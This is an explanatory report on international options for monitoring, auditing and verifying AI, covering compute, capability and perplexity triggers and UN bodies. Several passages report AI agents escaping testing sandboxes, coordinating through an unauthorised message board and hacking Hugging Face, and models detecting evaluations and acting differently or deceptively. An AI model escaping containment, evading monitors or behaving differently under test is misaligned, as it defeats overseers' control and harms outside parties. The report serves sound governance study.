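# International options for monitoring and auditing AI and machine-learning systems

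## What monitoring, auditing and verifying AI involve

International monitoring and auditing of AI means checking, across national borders, how people build and use AI systems. Proposals range from voluntary company reports to inspectors in data centres. Some of these systems are ordinary machine-learning software, which learns patterns from past records to do tasks such as ranking welfare claims or flagging X-rays for a second look. Others are frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it trails the best by no more than a year on a broad set of capability tests, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category as the best models improve.

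A model's developer is the organisation that trains it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or a welfare agency. Much of the difficulty in monitoring and auditing AI arises because the two hold different records and are often in different countries.

### From chips to the hospital

In a hypothetical case, a company in one country trains a general-purpose model. A hospital in another country rents access to it over the internet and uses it to sort referral letters by urgency.

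The company first needs thousands of chips, which it buys, or rents from a cloud provider. This stage leaves a lot of physical evidence. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by a group of independent scientists, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and big data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Outsiders can trace shipments and study satellite pictures of buildings, but they cannot see the workload, which is the job the chips are doing. The data-centre operator knows the workload in outline, and the developer knows it in detail.

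Developers and data workers then collect, clean and filter the data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the aims of this work include removing duplicates and harmful content, and sometimes examples that contain dangerous knowledge. Outsiders can see little of this beyond any summary the developer chooses to publish. Different developers may also carry out different stages, so a firm that adapts somebody else's model for hospitals may not know what went into the original.

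Training follows, and for a frontier model it can occupy the chips for months. The developer keeps the settings, the logs of computing use and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The cloud provider knows how much capacity it sold and to whom. A power meter on the building would show that the chips were busy, but not what they were computing.

Before release, the developer tests the model. It often wants to test a version with most of the safety restrictions removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Outsiders usually learn the results from a system card, a document in which the developer describes the model's properties and risks. They may learn nothing about a model used only inside the company. Brundage and colleagues treat this internal use as a main reason to examine whole companies and not just products, since a model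 can cause harm without being released to customers.

After release, anyone with an account can send the model questions and read its answers, which assessors call black-box access. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as its written reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything, including the training data and the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds). Some developers publish the weights, which lets anyone run and study the model without asking permission.

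Once the hospital starts using the system, it holds the most informative evidence: the letters, the rankings, the cases where a doctor overruled the system, and the complaints. The developer sees the requests sent to its servers but would not normally learn what happened to the patient. The developer may also update the model, so a finding that was sound in March could mislead people by April. Brundage and colleagues think some audit conclusions could become outdated within days or weeks.

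This sequence is a poor fit for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the usual three stages, adapted from international standards (design and development, testing and deployment, operation and monitoring), but only so that its advice fits existing rules. It acknowledges that agents blur the boundaries between the stages and that tests before release are a weak guide to what an agent will do in use. This makes checks during operation and monitoring more important, where the evidence is scattered among thousands of deployers.

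### Four questions about one system

Suppose the developer tells the hospital that its model ranks fewer than 2% of urgent letters as routine. The hospital, or somebody acting on its behalf, might want four kinds of check.

| Activity | The question | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | What is happening, and has it changed? | Every month, staff count the urgent letters that the model ranked as routine. |
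| Evaluation | What can the model do, or what does it tend to do? | A laboratory runs the model on letters whose correct ranking doctors have already settled. |
| Audit | Does the system or organisation meet stated criteria? | An examiner compares records, staff practice and test results with a safety standard and reports a conclusion. |
| Verification | Is this particular claim true? | A checker finds out whether the developer really ran the test it described, on the version that the hospital now uses. |

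Definitions of these terms vary. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model or of the organisation behind it, and their frontier AI audit combines evaluation with verification. They include both because a verifier has little to check when a company claims very little ("we thought about safety before deploying this system"). The auditor therefore also needs an outside standard to hold the company to.

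The Scientific Advisory Board uses "verification" more broadly, to cover one party's ability to attest to what another party has done without exposing the system's security or trade secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use the word in a sense closer to arms control, meaning a check that every party to an agreement follows its rules. They also point to a limit that applies to all of these definitions. An inspector might prove that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing power, but that amount might have little to do with the danger that worried people. The hospital has the same problem if the developer's test was real and the score was accurate, but the test letters looked nothing like the hospital's own.

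### Who does the checking

The developer's own staff know the system best, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a launch date.

A developer can instead hire an outside laboratory, which brings a new perspective. However, the developer usually writes the contract, the public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence what the laboratory tests, when it tests, and whether it publishes. Strictly, a third party is independent of both the organisation being examined and that organisation's customers. Being paid by the organisation does not by itself rule out independence, since companies also pay their financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work on standard terms and observe a cooling-off period when they move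 between auditing and industry.

More independent evaluators tend to have less access. Insiders can see everything but have reasons to judge it favourably, while most third-party evaluators today get only black-box access. There is some evidence that deeper co-operation helps. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. However, those developers had agreed to the tests, so we can infer little from these cases about testing an unwilling developer's models.

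The examiner's task depends on how willing the other side is to be examined. In a cooperative setting, both sides want to know the answer, and the examiner looks for honest mistakes and flattering presentation. In an adversarial setting, the examiner has to allow for forged logs and undisclosed machines. Brundage and colleagues use the term "treaty-grade verification" for a check that holds up even if the other side takes every chance to deceive. They grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much confidence the conclusion deserves, and in January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible.

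Verification is hardest between rival states. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would have to confirm both that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing were what it said they were and that there were no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. Even a perfect audit of the declared sites would not help them find hidden ones, so they would rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence services and, to a lesser extent, satellite images. These checks matter because a state may refuse to restrain its own developers if it suspects that a rival is secretly continuing development.

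### Four routes to verification

According to the Scientific Advisory Board, researchers cannot yet examine a model's internals reliably enough to prove its properties to another party. Checks therefore mostly rely on evidence from outside the model, such as how much computing power went into it or whether the developer followed its testing protocol. The board names four ways of checking.

- **Human-led audits:** people from an outside institution examine the developer's work, which takes some access and some trust.
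- **Software mechanisms:** engineers set up audit trails that are difficult to falsify, possibly with the help of cryptography.
- **Hardware mechanisms:** engineers build or attach devices that produce evidence of what a developer's or operator's machines have been doing.
- **Whistleblower protections:** the law shields employees so that they can credibly confirm or contradict what their employer claims.

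These methods suit different settings. An audit requires someone to give the auditor access. Hardware-based methods appeal most where the parties cannot agree on an auditor they all trust, but specialists disagree about whether they can work between states. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

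### Why national checks fall short

The Scientific Advisory Board notes that the EU, the United States and China have each arranged for oversight bodies to audit AI developers and for developers to report on their own systems. It adds that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. In the invented case, the hospital's regulator can enter the hospital but has no right to enter the developer's offices abroad, where most of the relevant records are.

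The developer can move as well, by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction, which the board identifies as a way round checks that depend on the location of chips. Because many models reach their users as a cloud service, one government's decision takes effect everywhere at once. In June 2026 a US export-control decision led the American developer Anthropic to switch off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that European users lost access abruptly, with no say in the decision and no means of appeal, and that the loss applied to all users. The episode concerned access, not safety, but users abroad depend on the developer's home government in the same way for both. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at a summit in November that a buyer country's ability to cut off a model in an emergency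 should be a condition of sale, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) records.

Few countries can examine the early stages themselves. IANS's *UN Chief* (2026) reports that in July Secretary-General António Guterres passed on warnings from the UN's scientific panel on AI, including one about the concentration of computing power in a handful of companies and countries. A country that hosts no frontier developer can still test the models that reach it, and it has good reason to. Models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles, so a model that passes tests in its developer's home country may still fail elsewhere.

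Harm from AI also crosses borders. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, told a Security Council meeting in September that no single country can contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Competition between countries makes the problem worse. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China were backing away from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country.

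None of this shows that an international inspectorate would work. Some governments would regard one as an intrusion, and even the location and capacity of a data centre can reveal strategic information. The usual precedents also fit AI less closely than they appear to. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) recommends considering audits, inspections and certification, but cautions that AI is decentralised, unlike civil aviation, shipping or nuclear energy. That seems to conflict with the Scientific Advisory Board's picture of a few companies and one dominant chipmaker, but each is right about a different stage. Frontier training takes place at a small number of very large sites, while AI is used in every hospital and welfare office that buys a subscription. An inspectorate modelled on nuclear safeguards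 might reach the training sites but would miss nearly all of the deployers.

As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI developers; the EU's oversight is regional. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance exist to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, along with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body to verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that did not sign.

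On 24 November Guterres was still urging the Security Council to agree on common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The day after his speech, a UN committee voted on a draft that would only affirm the UN's role in convening talks on non-military AI. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United States and the European Union were among the objectors, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

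## Deciding what an international framework must cover

An agreement that AI should be safe gives inspectors nothing specific to check. An international framework must also define whom it covers, what they must do or refrain from doing, and what would count as a breach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to turn goals into concrete, checkable claims before it compares ways of verifying them. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on the history of nuclear weapons verification and calls definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)".

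### Turning a goal into a checkable claim

A claim is ready to check when it specifies an actor, an activity, a measurable quantity, a threshold, the evidence that would settle the question, and the error the parties will accept. Here are two common goals in that form, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | "No dangerous model is released untested" | "Welfare algorithms do not discriminate" |
|---|---|---|
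| Actor | Any company that trains a general-purpose model above an agreed size | Any public agency that uses software to pick benefit claims for fraud checks |
| Activity | Giving anyone outside the training team access to the model, including the company's other staff | Flagging a claim for investigation |
| Quantity | How far access to the model raises novices' success rate in a simulated attack | The share of honest claimants whom the software flags, by group |
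| Threshold | Less than 5 percentage points | The highest group's rate is at most 1.25 times the lowest |
| Evidence | Test records, and proof that the tested version is the one in use | A year of decisions, and the true status of a random sample of claims |
| Acceptable error | A 1 in 20 chance of passing a model that is over the line | A 1 in 20 chance of clearing an agency that is over the line |

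A developer could meet the goal about dangerous models by testing a model, finding it dangerous and releasing it anyway, so the threshold has to apply to the test's result. The goal is also circular, because nobody knows which models are dangerous until someone tests them. The rule therefore has to use some other feature, such as the size of the training run, to identify the models that need testing.

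A rule that applies only to publicly released systems would not cover incidents during development. For example, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test that could measure how much a model helps novices carry out a biological attack. Novices work through a simulation of the attack's core steps, with and without access to the model, and testers measure how much access raises the success rate. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed unaided and 15% succeed with a model at the threshold. With 100 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on that five-point difference is about nine points, so the test could not distinguish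 the model from a harmless one. Cutting the margin to two points would take roughly 2,100 people in each group. If negotiators set a strict threshold without specifying the acceptable error, they will not know whether anyone can afford to enforce it.

For the welfare goal, the main difficulty is choosing which quantity to measure. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, and 10% of claims are wrong in group A and 5% in group B. In both groups, the software flags 80% of the wrong claims and 10% of the honest ones, so by the measure in the table it treats the groups identically. But in group A it flags 800 wrong claims and 900 honest ones, so 47% of its flags are correct. In group B it flags 400 wrong claims and 950 honest ones, so only 30% are correct. An investigator who follows up a flag is therefore more likely to be investigating an honest person in group B than in group A.

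The agency cannot tune this away. Let *w* be the share of claims that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong claims that the software flags, and *f* the share of honest claims that it flags. Then:

share of flags that are correct = *cw* / (*cw* + *f*(1 − *w*))

If *c* and *f* are equal across the groups but *w* differs, the result must also differ, unless the software never flags an honest person. An agreement that bans discrimination without specifying which measure must be equal would let each agency report whichever one it passes.

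The evidence is also hard to collect and interpret. An agency learns the truth only about claims it investigates, so it would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. It may also have no record of claimants' ethnicity or disability. Results for small groups are noisy. Among 200 honest claimants, a true rate of 10% could appear as 6% or 14% in one year's records.

Inspectors can miss a breach or wrongly accuse someone who complied, and unless they gather more evidence, reducing one error usually increases the other. Panda argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. That advice suits AI because an imperfect check can still be useful. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists deterrence and confidence-building as purposes of verification, along with catching violations, and anyone considering cheating must expect repeated checks. If each quarterly check has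 a 50% chance of exposing a breach, four independent checks have a 94% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.5⁴). The real figure would be lower, because someone who has evaded one check will probably use the same method again.

### What a framework could cover

Two UN bodies have drawn up lists that can help decide what a framework must cover, though the lists overlap less than one might expect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names five things a verifier could track: computing capacity, compliance with declared protocols, data and training practices, the location of AI capacities, and use in a particular industry. Its brief covers only frontier AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, has seven domains, which range from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, the environment, human rights, culture and children. These domains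 organise evidence about how AI affects people and are not meant as a checklist for inspectors.

The board considers several things verifiable now or soon: the amount, allocation and location of computing power, the origin of training data, and compliance with safety-testing protocols. What a checker can measure about the other objects depends mainly on who keeps records.

| Object | Whose list names it | What people can measure today | What they cannot |
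|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Board | Chips in use, their energy consumption and their location, at declared sites | Capacity at sites that nobody has declared or found |
| Data | Board | Where the training data came from, if the developer kept records | How a particular set of data shaped the model's behaviour |
| Model capabilities | Panel | Scores on set tasks, and how much help novices get | The most that the model could do with better tools or prompting |
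| Safeguards | Both | Whether the developer followed its protocol, and how often known attacks succeed | Whether the safeguards would withstand an attack that nobody has tried |
| Internal use | Neither | Staff accounts, logs and computing time, if the company opens them | Use that the logs leave out |
| Deployment | Both | Customers, countries and industries, from the records of providers and deployers | What people do with published weights on their own machines |
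| Incidents | Neither | Events that somebody has reported | The true number of events |
| Effects on rights | Panel | Error rates by group, where an agency records outcomes | Harm to people who never enter the records, such as those who give up applying |
| Effects on work | Panel | Jobs, pay and hiring by occupation | How much of a change AI caused |
| Effects on the environment | Panel | Electricity and water use at a metered data centre | One model's share, where the operator does not track workloads |

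Most of these measurements require help from whoever holds the records. Training compute is about the easiest quantity to define, yet about half of the 1,102 notable models in the research nonprofit Epoch AI's database have no compute figure. Our World in Data points out that many of the missing figures are for the newest leading models.

Statistics on work and the environment often exist, but it is uncertain how much of the change they record was caused by AI. A labour ministry can count the clerks who lost their jobs, but to estimate how many would have kept them without AI, it needs a comparison, perhaps with similar firms that adopted AI later. A framework can cover such effects through monitoring and research, but there is nothing to verify until a company or state has made a specific promise about them.

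### Training compute as the trigger

A trigger is the fact that brings a developer or deployer under the rules. For frontier AI, the usual candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that relies on this advance estimate. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider would confirm the notice before granting access to the chips.

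Our World in Data put the growth in compute used for notable models at about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest compute estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Regulators could expect a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to cover every leading model if capability simply followed compute.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, undercut that expectation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. He credited rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

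A fixed compute threshold can go out of date within a few years. Suppose that training a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and that better methods divide this number by *g* every year. The requirement falls below a threshold of *T* operations after ln(10²⁶/*T*) / ln *g* years. For a threshold of 10²⁵, that is about 2.1 years if *g* is 3 and 1.3 years if *g* is 6. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore keeps it effective for about one to two more years.

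Anthropic favours lowering the training-compute threshold. When it backed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, it described 10²⁶ FLOPs as a starting point, and since June it has recommended 10²⁵. According to a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the higher threshold alone would miss some capable models and has already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, although he does not have the rivals' figures. A lower threshold also means more developers to supervise and smaller clusters to find. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wanted to start with large training runs to spare smaller organisations.

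The disclosure is a problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring the biggest clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum commenter gives the example of Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If modest clusters are enough, the publications would also help people whom nobody is monitoring. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic spoke only of "most" models, so its largest ones may still exceed 10²⁶. That seems right, and it means that tracking compute can still give early notice of the largest runs, but regulators can't assume that runs below 10²⁶ are harmless.

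### Capability and use as triggers

A capability threshold is more closely tied to potential harm than a compute threshold. Some developers already publish safety frameworks that specify which abilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rules cover any model that reaches the threshold, however little compute went into it, so they still apply when better algorithms reduce the compute needed.

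The drawback is that everything then depends on the tests. After the 2024 Seoul summit on AI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role policymakers expected. Some of the difficulties have since grown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become even more aware of when they are being evaluated (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, in which case a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Tests also come late, because by the time testers can measure a capability, the developer has trained the model and its staff may be using it.

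A use-based trigger depends on what the system decides and about whom, regardless of the model's size. The welfare agency's fraud software might be trained in an afternoon on an ordinary office computer, so neither a plausible compute threshold nor a test for weapons knowledge would cover it. Under a use-based trigger, the duty would apply because the software affects people's income. Governments can also usually find the deployers, since many are public bodies or hold licences.

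Rules based on how a system is used do not cover models that a company keeps to itself. They also encourage misleading labels, since an agency can call its software "decision support" and say that a human makes every decision, even if staff accept nearly all of the software's flags.

A framework can use different triggers for different duties. Compute could trigger advance notice, a test result could trigger safeguards, and use in welfare or medicine could trigger record-keeping and a right of appeal. California's law suggests a way to start before anyone knows the right thresholds. It requires frontier companies to disclose the evidence behind their own risk practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. That evidence could then inform stricter rules.

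### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

OpenAI has suggested a measure somewhere between compute and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on 22 November 2026, Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

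A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that really came next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. This is zero for a perfect prediction and rises as the prediction gets worse. Over a text of *N* tokens, the average is:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

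Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, the same as a fair coin toss.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that log perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on common limits and not to cross one until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

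Altman and Brockman propose loosening the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Of the six parts of a checkable claim, their proposal has an actor (frontier developers), an activity (building models past a limit) and a quantity. It has no number for the first limit, and Constantin notes that it also leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

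Perplexity avoids one fault of compute thresholds. If a developer learns to train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the compute, the new model could fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity would stay the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two people at METR, an organisation that assesses frontier models, who welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures. One called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. The other wasn't sure it was the right metric for pacing development but preferred it to compute alone, because efficiency gains explain much of the recent acceleration.

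Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, and argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, when it later learns from rewards to write code or solve scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

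The index is Anthropic's own, and Radar Digital cautions that its scores come from different test set-ups, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. The general point does not depend on them. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with nearly all of the company's progress in that time coming from later training.

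Kaplan also objects that developers could respond by altering their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, with almost no drawback. They could also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce behaviour that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, so a badly designed limit might make models more dangerous.

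Comparing companies is harder still because, as Davidmanheim points out, Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 100 on a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, even though their predictions are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this, but the developers would still have to use the same test passages and keep them out of their training data.

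No one knows exactly what a given limit would prevent, either. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but that measured capabilities have not accelerated to match and researchers disagree about why. A limit at 0.70 might come too late for one dangerous ability and earlier than necessary for another.

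Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists principles for legislation set out by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They include evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. These measures relate more directly to the danger than perplexity does, but they are harder to reduce to a number that a rival state could check. Employee-like access is also a lot to ask of a country that suspects the evaluator of spying.

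### Frontier risks or everyday harms

Limits on compute or perplexity would bind a small number of companies, while most governments are buyers and users of AI. When the UN Panel released its report in July, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities increase (United Nations, 2026). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, stressed that the benefits go to places that already have institutions, skills and data. Elsewhere, he said, AI can put people out of work, deepen inequality and make communities rely on systems whose designers never considered them. The two statements are compatible, but they suggest different priorities for a new body with a small budget.

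Supporters of covering frontier AI first can cite what the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls an evidence challenge: by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. A government can suspend faulty welfare software and repay the people it wronged, even if repayment doesn't undo an eviction, but it may be unable to stop or repair the harm after a catastrophe. Supporters can also argue for a division of labour, since any country can regulate its own welfare agency without a treaty but none can restrain a foreign developer alone.

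The opposing case is that ordinary systems already make decisions about people. A country's legal power over its welfare agency is of little use if the software comes from abroad, the supplier keeps the records and the regulator employs nobody who can read them. International help with testing and training would make a difference there, whereas an inspectorate for frontier laboratories would protect such a country from a risk it may consider remote. Its government would be helping to legitimise rules written mainly with a few rich countries' companies in mind, and might reasonably ask for something in return.

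The argument for a division of labour is persuasive for inspection but less so for money and expertise. Intrusive cross-border checks make most sense for frontier developers. National regulators can inspect welfare, hiring and health systems if they have shared test methods, access to suppliers' records and trained staff. A framework could cover both kinds of system, but its drafters would have to write triggers for the second kind from the beginning. If the only trigger is 10²⁵ training operations, the framework excludes the welfare agency's software however many people it harms, and poorer countries would have to rely on a promise to add such systems later.

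## What the United Nations has set up and what it has left undecided

The *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the UN's first global instrument on AI, covers the ordinary systems that a compute threshold would miss. The 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. It isn't a treaty. States report to UNESCO periodically on what they have done to implement it, but those that have done little face no penalty.

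### UNESCO's two assessments

UNESCO has published two tools to help states apply the Recommendation. In one, the readiness assessment, a national team answers questions about its country's laws, economy, schools and research, social conditions and technical infrastructure, then writes a report with recommendations. Dozens of countries have begun or finished an assessment. The report might show that a health ministry has no rules for buying AI, or that a data-protection authority has no technical staff.

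UNESCO wrote the ethical impact assessment mainly for public bodies that buy AI, and each assessment covers a single system. The buyer uses it to identify who the system will affect, what could go wrong for them and what the buyer will do about it. A welfare agency that completed it before signing a contract would have a reason to ask for error rates by group while the supplier was most eager to win its business.

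Both tools rely on the honesty and skill of the people who fill them in. UNESCO does not send anyone to test the welfare software, and a country can score well on readiness while its agencies use bad systems. The assessments also contain few thresholds, so they are hard to fail. They are better seen as preparation for monitoring, since they show a government which records it lacks and which officials would have to keep them.

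American participation has also been unsteady. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### Lessons from planes, ships and reactors

In 2024 the UN system examined its older agencies for lessons on AI. More than 40 UN entities contributed to the white paper, which was issued by the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination. Its three precedents, civil aviation, shipping and nuclear energy, work quite differently from one another, in ways that matter for AI.

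The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments, checking whether a country's aviation authority has adequate laws, trained inspectors and a working licensing system. It leaves that authority to oversee the airlines. The International Maritime Organization audits its member states in a similar way. The International Atomic Energy Agency goes further by sending inspectors to nuclear sites to compare the material they find with the state's declared accounts.

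If the UN copied the way aviation is audited, its auditors would visit a country's health regulator rather than a hospital that uses AI. They would check whether the regulator employs anyone who can read a developer's test records, and whether the law lets that person demand them. This would be much less intrusive than inspecting companies, and it could reach thousands of deployers through one national office. However, every airliner is registered in one state, which is responsible for its condition, and general-purpose models have no such registration. The developer's home state, the state that hosts the servers and the state where the hospital operates could therefore each hold one of the others responsible.

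Nuclear-style inspections have a different problem when applied to AI. Inspectors can account for uranium because moving it leaves less behind, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory could balance while a second copy ran elsewhere.

Some of the white paper's less ambitious recommendations would be easier to carry out. It proposes sandboxes, which are controlled settings where regulators could develop common methods for assessing and monitoring risk. It also recommends that the UN build its own detailed AI expertise and support both voluntary and mandatory reporting by companies. But the recommendations were addressed to UN bodies and did not commit any government to act.

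### The agency that the UN's advisers did not recommend

A separate group, the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, published *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. Its members considered an international AI agency but decided against recommending one at that point. They said that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need an institution with the power to monitor, report, verify and enforce.

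The condition was sensible but had no threshold. The advisers did not define "more serious", name a measurement that would show it, or say who would decide that the time had come. Two years later, governments can look at the same run of incidents and disagree about whether it meets the condition. (The proposals for an agency itself belong with the choice of institution, later on.)

The advisers' second concern was who takes part. They looked at seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. These exclusions are the best argument for doing some of the work at the UN, even if a smaller group could do it faster, because a monitoring scheme run by those seven countries would collect little evidence from the places where models perform worst.

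Governments took up the advisers' two least intrusive ideas, a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. They promised both in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted at the UN's Summit of the Future that same month. The General Assembly created them on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The resolution limits both to non-military AI.

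### What the Panel may do

The Panel assesses existing research. According to CADE (2026), a civil-society project on digital governance, it has 40 members from all UN regions. They serve in a personal capacity. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the Panel's mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. Analysts at Fudan University say its task is to record where the world's scientists agree and disagree, so that governments have a common basis for discussing policy. The Panel publishes an annual report, and shorter thematic briefs on subjects that change too fast for a yearly report.

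The resolution gives the Panel no power to enter a developer's offices, demand logs, test a model before release or determine that a company has broken a rule. The Panel can't audit governments either, and it has no legal means of making a developer answer its letters.

In September 2026 the Panel's brief on AI agents described how agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This arrangement gave diplomats an account from a UN scientific body within about two months of the event.

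But this incident had a victim outside the company that made the agents. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face compiled a forensic timeline of about 17,600 actions over five days. OpenAI also published its own account. If the agents had escaped only into another part of the developer's own network, and the developer had told nobody, the Panel would have had nothing to assess and no way to know that it had missed an incident.

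### What the Panel found in July

In its first report, the Panel warned above all that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio also referred to mounting evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, raised a different concern, that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits.

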